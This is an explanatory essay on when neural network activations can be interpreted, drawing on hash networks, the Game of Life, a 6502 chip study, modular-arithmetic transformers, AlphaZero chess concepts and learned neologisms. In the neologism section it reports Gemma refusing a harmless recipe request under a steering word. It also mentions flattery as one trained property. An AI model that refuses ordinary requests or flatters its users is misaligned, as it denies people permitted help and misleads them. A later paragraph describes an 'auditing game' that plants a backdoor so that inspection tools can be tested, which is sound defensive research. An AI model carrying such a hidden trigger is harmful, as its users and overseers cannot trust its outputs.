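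Alex could read the last two layers at once. For each of 16 bytes, they compare the computed value v with a stored value x by calculating

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 × ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

If x is 5, then v = 5 gives 0 − 0 + 1 = 1, v = 6 gives 0 − 2 + 2 = 0, and v = 8 gives 2 − 6 + 4 = 0. Any v below 5 also gives 0. The final output is 1 only if all 16 bytes match.

The same approach didn't work on the rest of the network, about 2,500 layers of weights. Alex spent hours tracing connections but couldn't interpret any part of it. Merging redundant nodes reduced their number from about 2 million to 75,000, but a program that searched for an input with a non-zero output still never finished.

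Alex succeeded by guessing what the whole network computed. The layer widths followed a 48-layer pattern that repeated 32 times, which reminded Alex of a hash function. Alex compared the second-to-last layer with the output of common hash functions and found that the network computed MD5, an older relative of SHA-256. Alex then ran an ordinary MD5 program, recorded the values of each variable and searched the network for the same sequences of numbers. Some groups of neurons matched the variables exactly, and others held values from the steps between them.

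By then Alex understood the network well enough to find a mistake its makers didn't know about, in how it encoded the length of texts over 32 characters. But the names Alex had found were names of variables in MD5, and they didn't help to find the hidden text. Alex found that text, two English words, by trying many pairs from a long list.

Understanding an activation can mean knowing which step of a procedure it belongs to or knowing what it implies about the input. A good label for a VGG activation gives both, because VGG works by finding things in the input. For a hash, a reader can know exactly which step a value belongs to and still not know what it implies about the input. Researchers have also matched activations to a known formula in networks that learned to add numbers using waves, but those values do have a meaning.

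### The argument from structure in the world

Jane Street's engineers wrote their network's weights by hand, while VGG learned its weights from photographs. This may explain why a reader can interpret VGG's intermediate activations but struggles with those of Jane Street's network. *Zoom In (2020)*, an essay on the connections inside image networks, argues that a reader can find meaningful algorithms in trained weights. A further question is why training would produce such algorithms.

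John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, proposes in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021) that most of the high-level concepts people use are natural, meaning that they follow divisions that exist in the physical world. For example, predicting where a car will go requires knowing how big its wheels are and how fast they turn, but not how the molecules in the tyres are arranged. This short summary of the wheels is enough to predict nearly all of their effects elsewhere, so any system that has to predict or recognise cars would do well to compute it.

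In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, Wentworth separates the claim that the world has such divisions from the claim that selection, by evolution or by training, will organise the inside of a system to match them. His example of a selected system is the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims towards sugar. A molecule on its surface gains phosphate groups when it senses sugar and loses them at a steady rate, and a second mechanism brings the number back to a baseline if the sugar level stays constant. The number of phosphate groups is therefore high when sugar is increasing and low when it is decreasing, which gives this intermediate state a plain meaning even though nobody designed it to have one.

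On this argument, a network is readable to the extent that it reflects structure in the world. VGG learned to classify photographs, in which things like wheels and fur recur. A hash function has no such structure to reflect, because its designers removed every regularity they could.

This explanation is good but unproven. Wentworth says in the interview that researchers don't yet have the right language for stating what "organised in modules" means, and he calls their measures "hacky". The 2021 project aimed for an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that could identify the natural divisions in any environment so that researchers could compare them with what a network learned. Without such a tool, the main evidence is a collection of matches like those in VGG. The later essay *The natural abstraction hypothesis* cites networks that represent trees simply, sometimes in a single neuron,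 but treats human values as a much less certain case.

The shopping example shows that structure in the world isn't enough to make intermediate values meaningful. Ann's bill and Ben's weight are facts about the world, and the method computes both exactly, but M1 corresponds to nothing in the shop. Structure in the world limits what the inputs and outputs can look like, but a procedure can use any values to get from one to the other. The faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied present a different problem, because they predict the labels of ordinary photographs, and so are structure in the world, but people can't see them.

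### Conway's Game of Life

If readable states came only from the physical world, a computation with no connection to that world should have none. The Game of Life, which John Conway designed in 1970, is a useful test. It takes place on an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead. Under the rules in Erickson's lecture *HashLife* (2024), a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three comes to life, and every other cell is dead in the next step.

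Predicting one cell a step ahead is easy, but predicting it a million steps ahead from a random start seems to require computing every step, much as computing a hash does. But the grid also produces patterns like this one, called a glider.

```
start        four steps later

. # . .      . . . .
. . # .      . . # .
# # # .      . . . #
. . . .      . # # #
```

The same five-cell shape has moved one cell down and one to the right. If nothing gets in its way, we can predict that after 4,000 steps it will be 1,000 cells further down and 1,000 further right, without computing the steps in between. The rules don't include gliders, and no cell moves. Still, "there is a glider here" is a short summary that predicts a lot about other parts of the grid, which is what Wentworth asks of a natural concept.

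Repeated patterns also make the game faster to compute. The HashLife algorithm stores what happened to each square block of cells and looks up the result when the same block appears again. This would not speed up SHA-256, whose states practically never repeat.

Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* uses the problem of finding gliders in the game as a stand-in for finding a strawberry in a model of physics that describes only quantum fields. The paper suggests that the same approach could locate hidden structure in AI systems.

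The Game of Life is therefore evidence against the narrow form of the argument. A computation can have readable states without any contact with the physical world, as long as it has recurring patterns that an observer can follow instead of their details. Whether its states are readable also depends on what the observer wants to learn from them. People have built working computers out of gliders in the game, so in principle someone could build one that calculates SHA-256. An observer could follow every glider as a signal passing from one part to another and still learn nothing about the message from the bits the gliders carry.

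### A microprocessor under the neuroscientist's tools

A computation can also have meaningful intermediate states that the usual tests describe wrongly. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I, and its nearly identical relative in the Atari game console. Other researchers had photographed the chip and reconstructed all its connections, so a simulator could track the state of each of its 3,510 transistors. Electrical engineers know how the chip works, from the transistors up to the circuits that fetch instructions, add numbers and store results. Jonas and Kording asked whether the standard methods of neuroscience would produce the same explanation.

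The simulated chip ran the openings of the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time by fixing it in the "on" state, and counted a game as broken if the chip failed to draw the game's first frame.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Transistors |
|---|---|
| Breaks all three games | 1,560 |
| Breaks two games | 200 |
| Breaks one game | 186 |
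| Breaks none | About 1,565 |

The chip's transistors carry out general operations, such as addition, for whichever program is running, and Donkey Kong is a program stored in the game's cartridge. Interpreting the 186 transistors the way researchers often interpret brain injuries would wrongly label some of them "Donkey Kong transistors" and others "Space Invaders transistors".

A transistor can seem specific to one game even though it does the same job in others. Suppose a faulty transistor in the adding circuit stops the carry into the highest of its eight binary digits, which is worth 128. A game still starts normally if all its sums before the first frame are below 128. A game that adds 100 and 50 gets 22 instead of 150 and may crash, so the transistor appears to matter only to that game.

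This mistake was easy to make with only three games. If a third of all games need some operation, the chance that exactly one of three randomly chosen games needs it is 3 × 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 44 per cent. In a test on 365 games, removing the same transistor would break about 120, and nobody would name it after a single game. Bau and colleagues could compare the damage across 365 classes when they ablated channels of the scene-trained VGG-16, so the evidence for their ski-resort channels is stronger.

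The transistors' responses were misleading in a similar way. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the pixel most recently sent to the screen. A few transistors switched on much more often at certain brightness levels, and a plot of them would look like a neuroscientist's plot of a cell that responds most to certain angles. But none of the five shown in the paper is directly involved in setting the brightness. Jonas and Kording suspect that the pattern comes from differences between stages of the game, since both the screen's brightness and the chip's work change from one stage to the next. The equivalent in VGG is a channel that seems to detect boats but actually responds to water.

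Jonas and Kording also applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which finds directions without labels, to the activity of all the chip's transistors. Some of the six directions it returned closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These matches were correct but explained little about how the chip processes information. Jonas and Kording had chosen the number six by hand because it gave the most interpretable results, and they showed the clearest matches.

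They don't conclude that the chip is beyond these methods in principle. They would have learned much more from disabling a transistor if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running, and someone who knew that chips contain adders could have looked for the adders. In Alex's search, too, the neurons in Jane Street's network made sense only after the guess that it computed a hash. *A dynamical perspective*, a paper on gene activity in single cells, takes the chip study as a warning for its own field, which also has rich measurements but no satisfying account of the mechanism.

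Ablation has a better chance of working on VGG than on the microprocessor. Whatever VGG has learned about snow is in its weights, so a channel specific to snow is at least possible, whereas no transistor could be specific to Donkey Kong because the game is stored on a cartridge. The warning about responses applies fully to VGG.

### What makes VGG a favourable case

Three conditions distinguish VGG's convolutional layers from the procedures above. They are reasons to expect readable channels, and each can fail.

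In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same thing, a small patch often shows what that thing is, and larger things consist of smaller ones, as a car consists of wheels and windows and a wheel of arcs and spokes. A patch of a photograph is therefore informative alone, as the tests with shuffled tiles showed, whereas a piece of a message doesn't help predict its hash. If the pixels of every ImageNet photograph were rearranged in the same random order, a network with only fully connected layers would learn exactly as well as before, because its architecture ignores which pixels are adjacent. VGG's three-by-three filters would no longer pick up edges, fur and wheels.

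The convolutional layers also preserve the layout of the picture. This lets a reader catch a wrong interpretation of a channel, though it doesn't supply the right one. If a supposed "wheel" channel activates over the road, it is clearly responding to something else. The same error would be much harder to notice in fc6, which is fully connected. SHA-256 keeps no such layout after the first few rounds, because each bit of its state soon depends on every part of the message processed so far.

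Finally, many classes share VGG's intermediate results. The network must recognise 1,000 categories with 512 channels at conv5_3, and a wheel detector helps with cars, buses and bicycles. Bau and colleagues found higher IoU scores for channels important to many classes, which fits this explanation.

An intermediate value that several outputs share can still mean nothing to a reader. In Strassen's method, Ann's bill and Ben's weight both use M1, but they have nothing in common that M1 could represent. Cars, buses and bicycles do have something in common, and people already had a word for it. If the classes that share a channel have only a statistical regularity in common, the channel may be just as useful to the network but have no name.

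## Telling an unfamiliar meaning from no meaning

When a channel's top images have nothing obvious in common, there are three possible explanations, all of which look like noise on an activation map. The activation may follow a simple rule that shows up only in other coordinates. It may track something real that people have no word for. Or it may have no description shorter than the computation that produces it, as with the late states of SHA-256.

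| Explanation | What points to it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar coordinates | A short formula predicts the activation for new inputs | Put the formula's values in place of the activations and see whether the network still works |
| A meaning without a word | People learn from examples to predict the activation, but can't describe it | Compare them with people who learned from unrelated examples |
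| Nothing shorter than the computation | Methods that find many kinds of meaning find none here | No single test settles it |

### A network that adds on a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever a sum reaches it, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers. Each number is input as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly memorised those, but needed about 10,000 passes over them before it got nearly all the other pairs right.

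One of the quantities the network computes from an input a is cos(wa), with w = 2π × 42/113. For the inputs 1 to 6 its values are −0.69, −0.04, 0.75, −1.00, 0.63 and 0.12. The five inputs with the highest values are 0, 35, 43, 70 and 78. Someone who looked for a shared feature in these inputs, as with a channel's top images, would find none. But if each input is an angle, and each step of 1 turns it by 42/113 of a full circle, these five inputs have the angles closest to zero.

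The network uses such waves because they turn addition into rotation. For w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

A 12-hour clock works the same way, with 12 in place of 113 and k = 1, so that each hour is 30 degrees. To add 7 hours to 8 o'clock:

```
8 is at 240°     cos = −0.500     sin = −0.866
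7 is at 210°     cos = −0.866     sin = −0.500

cos of the sum = (−0.500 × −0.866) − (−0.866 × −0.500) = 0
sin of the sum = (−0.866 × −0.866) + (−0.500 × −0.500) = 1
```

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90 degrees, which is 3 o'clock. The network never reads off the angle, however. It scores every possible answer c with

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

which equals 1 for the right answer and less for all the others. On the clock, 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9 scores −1.

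With 113 numbers, a single wave hardly separates the best answer from the runner-up. For k = 14, the answer eight places from the right one scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up five waves, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Their scores for that wrong answer are about 1.00, −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. If the waves had equal weight, the wrong answer would total 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

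Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network and measuring its loss, which falls as the network gives more probability to the right answers.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas using one wave each | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five waves in the final scores | 0.00000007 |
| In the hidden layer, keep only the ten directions for the five waves | 0.00000012 |
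| In the hidden layer, remove only those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Guessing | 4.73 |

Removing any one of the five waves from the final scores also seriously harmed the network's performance, while removing any other wave did no harm. Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations with their description, and the network worked as well as before. This is stronger evidence than the ablations of VGG channels, which show that the network depends on a channel but not that the channel's label is right.

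### Choosing the coordinates

Almost any list of numbers looks simple in coordinates designed for that list, so a simple picture is weak evidence by itself. The waves are convincing because the same five recur throughout the network and because replacing neurons with formulas barely changed the network's results. For a less tidy network, it is safest to choose the coordinates on one set of inputs, test the formula on another, and repeat both steps on an untrained copy.

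The wrong coordinates can also make a simple computation look hard to interpret. Networks learn both addition and multiplication modulo a prime, but earlier analyses found that networks doing multiplication used every wave at once, which suggested a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the choice of waves, which suit addition but not multiplication.

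Modulo 7, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number except 0 is a power of 3. To multiply 2 by 6, we can write them as 3² and 3³ and add the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. This is correct, since 12 − 7 = 5. The exponents are called discrete logarithms. When the researchers analysed the network with waves that run through the numbers in order of their discrete logarithms, only a few waves were left and the neurons fell into groups by frequency. The network was doing the same rotation as the network that adds.

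For an image network, suitable coordinates may be an angle or a spacing, like those Dey and colleagues recovered from edge filters. A channel that seems to respond to a random mix of curves may make sense once someone plots its activation against the curves' orientation. But nobody has a list of all the coordinates worth trying.

### Chess ideas that grandmasters could learn

A meaning can also be unfamiliar because people have never needed the idea. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves.

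For a given position, AlphaZero's search produces a best line of play and several worse ones. Schut and colleagues recorded a layer's activations after each move of every line. They then looked for a direction, with as few non-zero weights as possible, along which the best line scored higher than the worse ones at every move. They treated each such direction as a candidate concept. They looked in two late layers where AlphaZero's own games gave more varied activations than grandmasters' games did.

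Most candidates were useless, so the researchers applied two filters. The first kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it. Before training, this version chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second kept a concept only if directions taken from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than directions taken from human games. It removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates.

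Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in the study. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
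|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but with this mix of gains, ties and losses it should be at least 0.3, so the improvement is less certain than it appears.

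In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop from g5, which provoked a pawn move to h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for a queen sacrifice to work several moves later, and without it the sacrifice would lose. Another puzzle for the same concept involved a quiet queen move and an unusual pawn sacrifice. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what the two have in common. Their closest description is a plan that uses the opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, often by improving the placement of pieces, and they doubt that this captures the whole idea.

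The grandmasters may have improved because they learned to expect strange moves from AlphaZero, not because they learned the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players this strong are less open to such an effect. The experiment would have been much stronger with a comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. The researchers did use this kind of control with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned less from random positions than from examples of a concept. The evidence that the directions carry something learnable is therefore better for the program than for people.

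The same design would suit a VGG channel that nobody can name. If people do well in Zimmermann and colleagues' two-photograph test with photographs from the channel's whole range, and better than people who studied another channel's photographs, they have learned something about what the channel responds to. If they also describe the channel in conflicting ways, they probably just lack a word for what it responds to.

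### New words for a model's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining such words. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so using a familiar word for a machine's concept brings in assumptions that may be false. Their example is a "sentiment neuron" that researchers found in a language model, whose activation correlated with the positive or negative tone of a text. They would call its concept sentiment-M, for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out. By the same reasoning, the channel that responded to cars' wheels, cows' legs and cats' paws should have its own name.

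They also want models to be able to use the words. Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent it. In one trial they had the model Gemma answer questions and score its own answers, then trained a word to stand for the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" this word, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not". One "extremely not" request, for a tiramisu recipe, produced a refusal. The word evidently means something to the model. A person learns less from it, mainly that Gemma gives effusive answers high scores and refusals low ones.

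In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words in a language model for seven simple properties, such as short answers or flattery. They then asked the model what each word meant and tested its definitions by using them in place of the word. On average, the new word closed 92 per cent of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples, the model's longer definition closed 83 per cent, and its first one-word synonym closed 25 per cent. For a word that made the model say "like" very often, the definition closed only 32 per cent, though the word itself worked fully.

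Gemma suggested a surprising synonym, "lack", for a word trained to produce single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4. The two models thus share a use of the word that people don't have.

VGG can't explain in words what a channel means, but the substitution test still applies in the form Nanda and colleagues gave it. If a coined label comes with a rule for when it applies, a reader can replace the channel's activations with the rule's output and check whether the class scores stay about the same.

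### When a search finds nothing

When a method finds no meaning in an activation, there may still be one. The multiplication networks looked unreadable until someone analyzed them using different waves. A failure is stronger evidence that there is no meaning if the method usually succeeds when there is one to find.

Suppose that 80 of 100 unreadable channels have a meaning, and that a method finds the meaning in 30 per cent of those 80 and never reports a meaning that isn't there. The method then finds nothing in 76 channels, 56 of which have a meaning, so a channel where it finds nothing still has a 74 per cent chance of having one. If the method instead finds 90 per cent of the meanings, it finds nothing in 28 channels, only 8 of which have a meaning, and the chance falls to 29 per cent.

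One way to measure that success rate is to plant a meaning in a network and see whether the method finds it. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, an online post from 2019, describes an "auditing game" in which one researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and another has to find the change using only tools for inspecting the network. A method that usually finds such changes deserves some trust when it finds nothing. But people can plant only the kinds of meaning they have thought of. Someone who had tested the ordinary waves on addition networks would have seen them work every time and then drawn the wrong conclusion about multiplication.

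Proving that an activation has no meaning would require an exact definition of meaning. One candidate is having a short description, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. There are so few short programs that fewer than one string of random bits in a thousand can have a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. Yet no general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program, and the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that any consistent system of axioms can prove a particular string to be complex only up to some limit. We therefore can't prove that a particular long string is patternless, even though most are.

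Shortness is also the wrong measure in some cases. *An Analogy for Interpretability*, an online essay, argues that a short description isn't necessarily interpretable. Its example is a program that plays perfect chess by listing every possible continuation and working backwards from the final positions. The program fits in a paragraph, but there are already 8,902 ways to play the first three moves, and no computer could ever finish the list. Someone who understands the program completely still can't say why a particular move wins.

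A narrower claim can be proved, that a value carries no information about something when read alone. Suppose a computation stores a secret bit by tossing a fair coin and inverting the bit if the coin shows heads. The stored value is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so nobody can learn anything about the secret from that value alone. Anyone who also sees the coin can work out the secret. Similarly, a VGG channel that means nothing alone may mean something together with another channel, so anyone reporting a negative result should state which channels the test covered.

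Without a proof, the best available evidence that an activation has no meaning is that methods able to find several kinds of planted meaning, including combinations of channels, find nothing in it, and that people taught with examples predict no better than a control group. It also helps to know how well the network handles new inputs. During the first 1,400 passes of training, the addition network memorised its training pairs without using the five waves, so there was no general rule to find yet. Success on new inputs suggests that a network has learned some regularity, but each of its intermediate states need not stand for part of that regularity, as M1 in Strassen's method shows.

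### Will stronger networks be easier to read?

Researchers disagree about which of these explanations will become common as networks improve. In the 2019 post, Evan Hubinger described the view of Chris Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of networks. Hubinger drew on long exchanges with Olah but warned that the post was his own interpretation. On this view, very simple models are easy to understand, and somewhat larger ones are messy because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need. Stronger models have clearer concepts, as GoogLeNet does compared with AlexNet. Olah expected concepts to keep getting clearer until roughly human-level performance, after which they would be "still crisp but now quite alien".

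Later measurements give mixed support to the predicted increase in clarity. GoogLeNet got the highest automated readability score of 835 image networks, but the more accurate networks in that group tended to score lower. This might be the start of the turn Olah predicted, or it might equally mean that accurate networks mix familiar elements across more channels, and the scores can't distinguish the two.

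Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, offer more direct evidence for unfamiliar concepts. They studied an 18-layer transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They tested how well simple classifiers could detect six ideas from chess teaching, such as control of the centre, from a layer's activations. Accuracy reached about 85 per cent in the early layers but was mostly between 50 and 65 per cent by layer 15. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations.

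The drop alone doesn't establish that. The last layers have to choose a move, so they may discard the ideas after using them, or hold them in a form that these classifiers can't detect. Classifiers trained on ordinary chess also did worse when the researchers shuffled the pieces' starting positions, by 4 to 11 percentage points for the best method. The early match with human ideas therefore depended partly on familiar positions.

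Others expect networks that learn from the same world to arrive at the same concepts. Some of the best evidence comes from *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, which found that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from AlphaZero's activations, though it was trained without human games. A program can therefore share most of its concepts with people and also have some that are new to them. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image generator on sums presented as pictures and found the same kind of waves as in the addition network, combined by the same identities. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led networks to qualitatively different methods for the same task.

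Huh and colleagues proposed the broadest version of this view, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in 2024. It holds that as networks grow, their representations become more alike, even between image and text networks, because all of them approach one statistical model of reality. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual similarity scores are inflated for large networks. Two unrelated layers score above zero, and the score rises with the number of channels. Studies also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks have more chances of a high score by luck.

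To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one network's list of images so that it no longer matched the other's, recalculated the similarity many times, and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced. The trend towards greater similarity in overall structure largely disappeared. Agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained, but agreement about how far apart they are did not. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes the conclusion that only neighbourhoods agree, finding that shared relations extend to the overall structure. It also finds that convergence weakens, both in neighbourhoods and in overall structure, as the test demands closer agreement on distances. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that some of the alignment may come from chance correlations, and calls for evidence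 about how a system uses its representations.

Complete agreement between networks would not make them readable to people. Gemma and Gemini agree on a meaning for "lack" that people don't share. Two networks could also agree perfectly about which photographs are neighbours without sharing any channels. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim doubt that growth will close the gap between networks and people, because systems that surpass people must at some point use ideas that people lack. The AlphaZero study supports this view for chess, though its evidence comes from only four players.

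A more sceptical position is that readable parts may not add up to an understanding of the whole, even when the concepts are familiar. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but Hewitt and colleagues point out that the map alone has not explained how the worm works. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain 512 neurons that only perform modular addition. VGG-16 has 512 channels in conv5_3 alone, and uses them to recognise 1,000 categories.

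Olah's reply, as evhub reports it, is that the explanation of a network might be as long as the Linux kernel's source code and still be faithful and understandable. People maintain that code, and no one needs to know all of it to fix an error in one part. The comparison holds only if a network's parts are as separable as those of a program that people organised so they could work on one part at a time. A reader could test this in VGG by explaining a group of channels using only a few image classes, then checking whether the explanation predicts what those channels do for the other classes.
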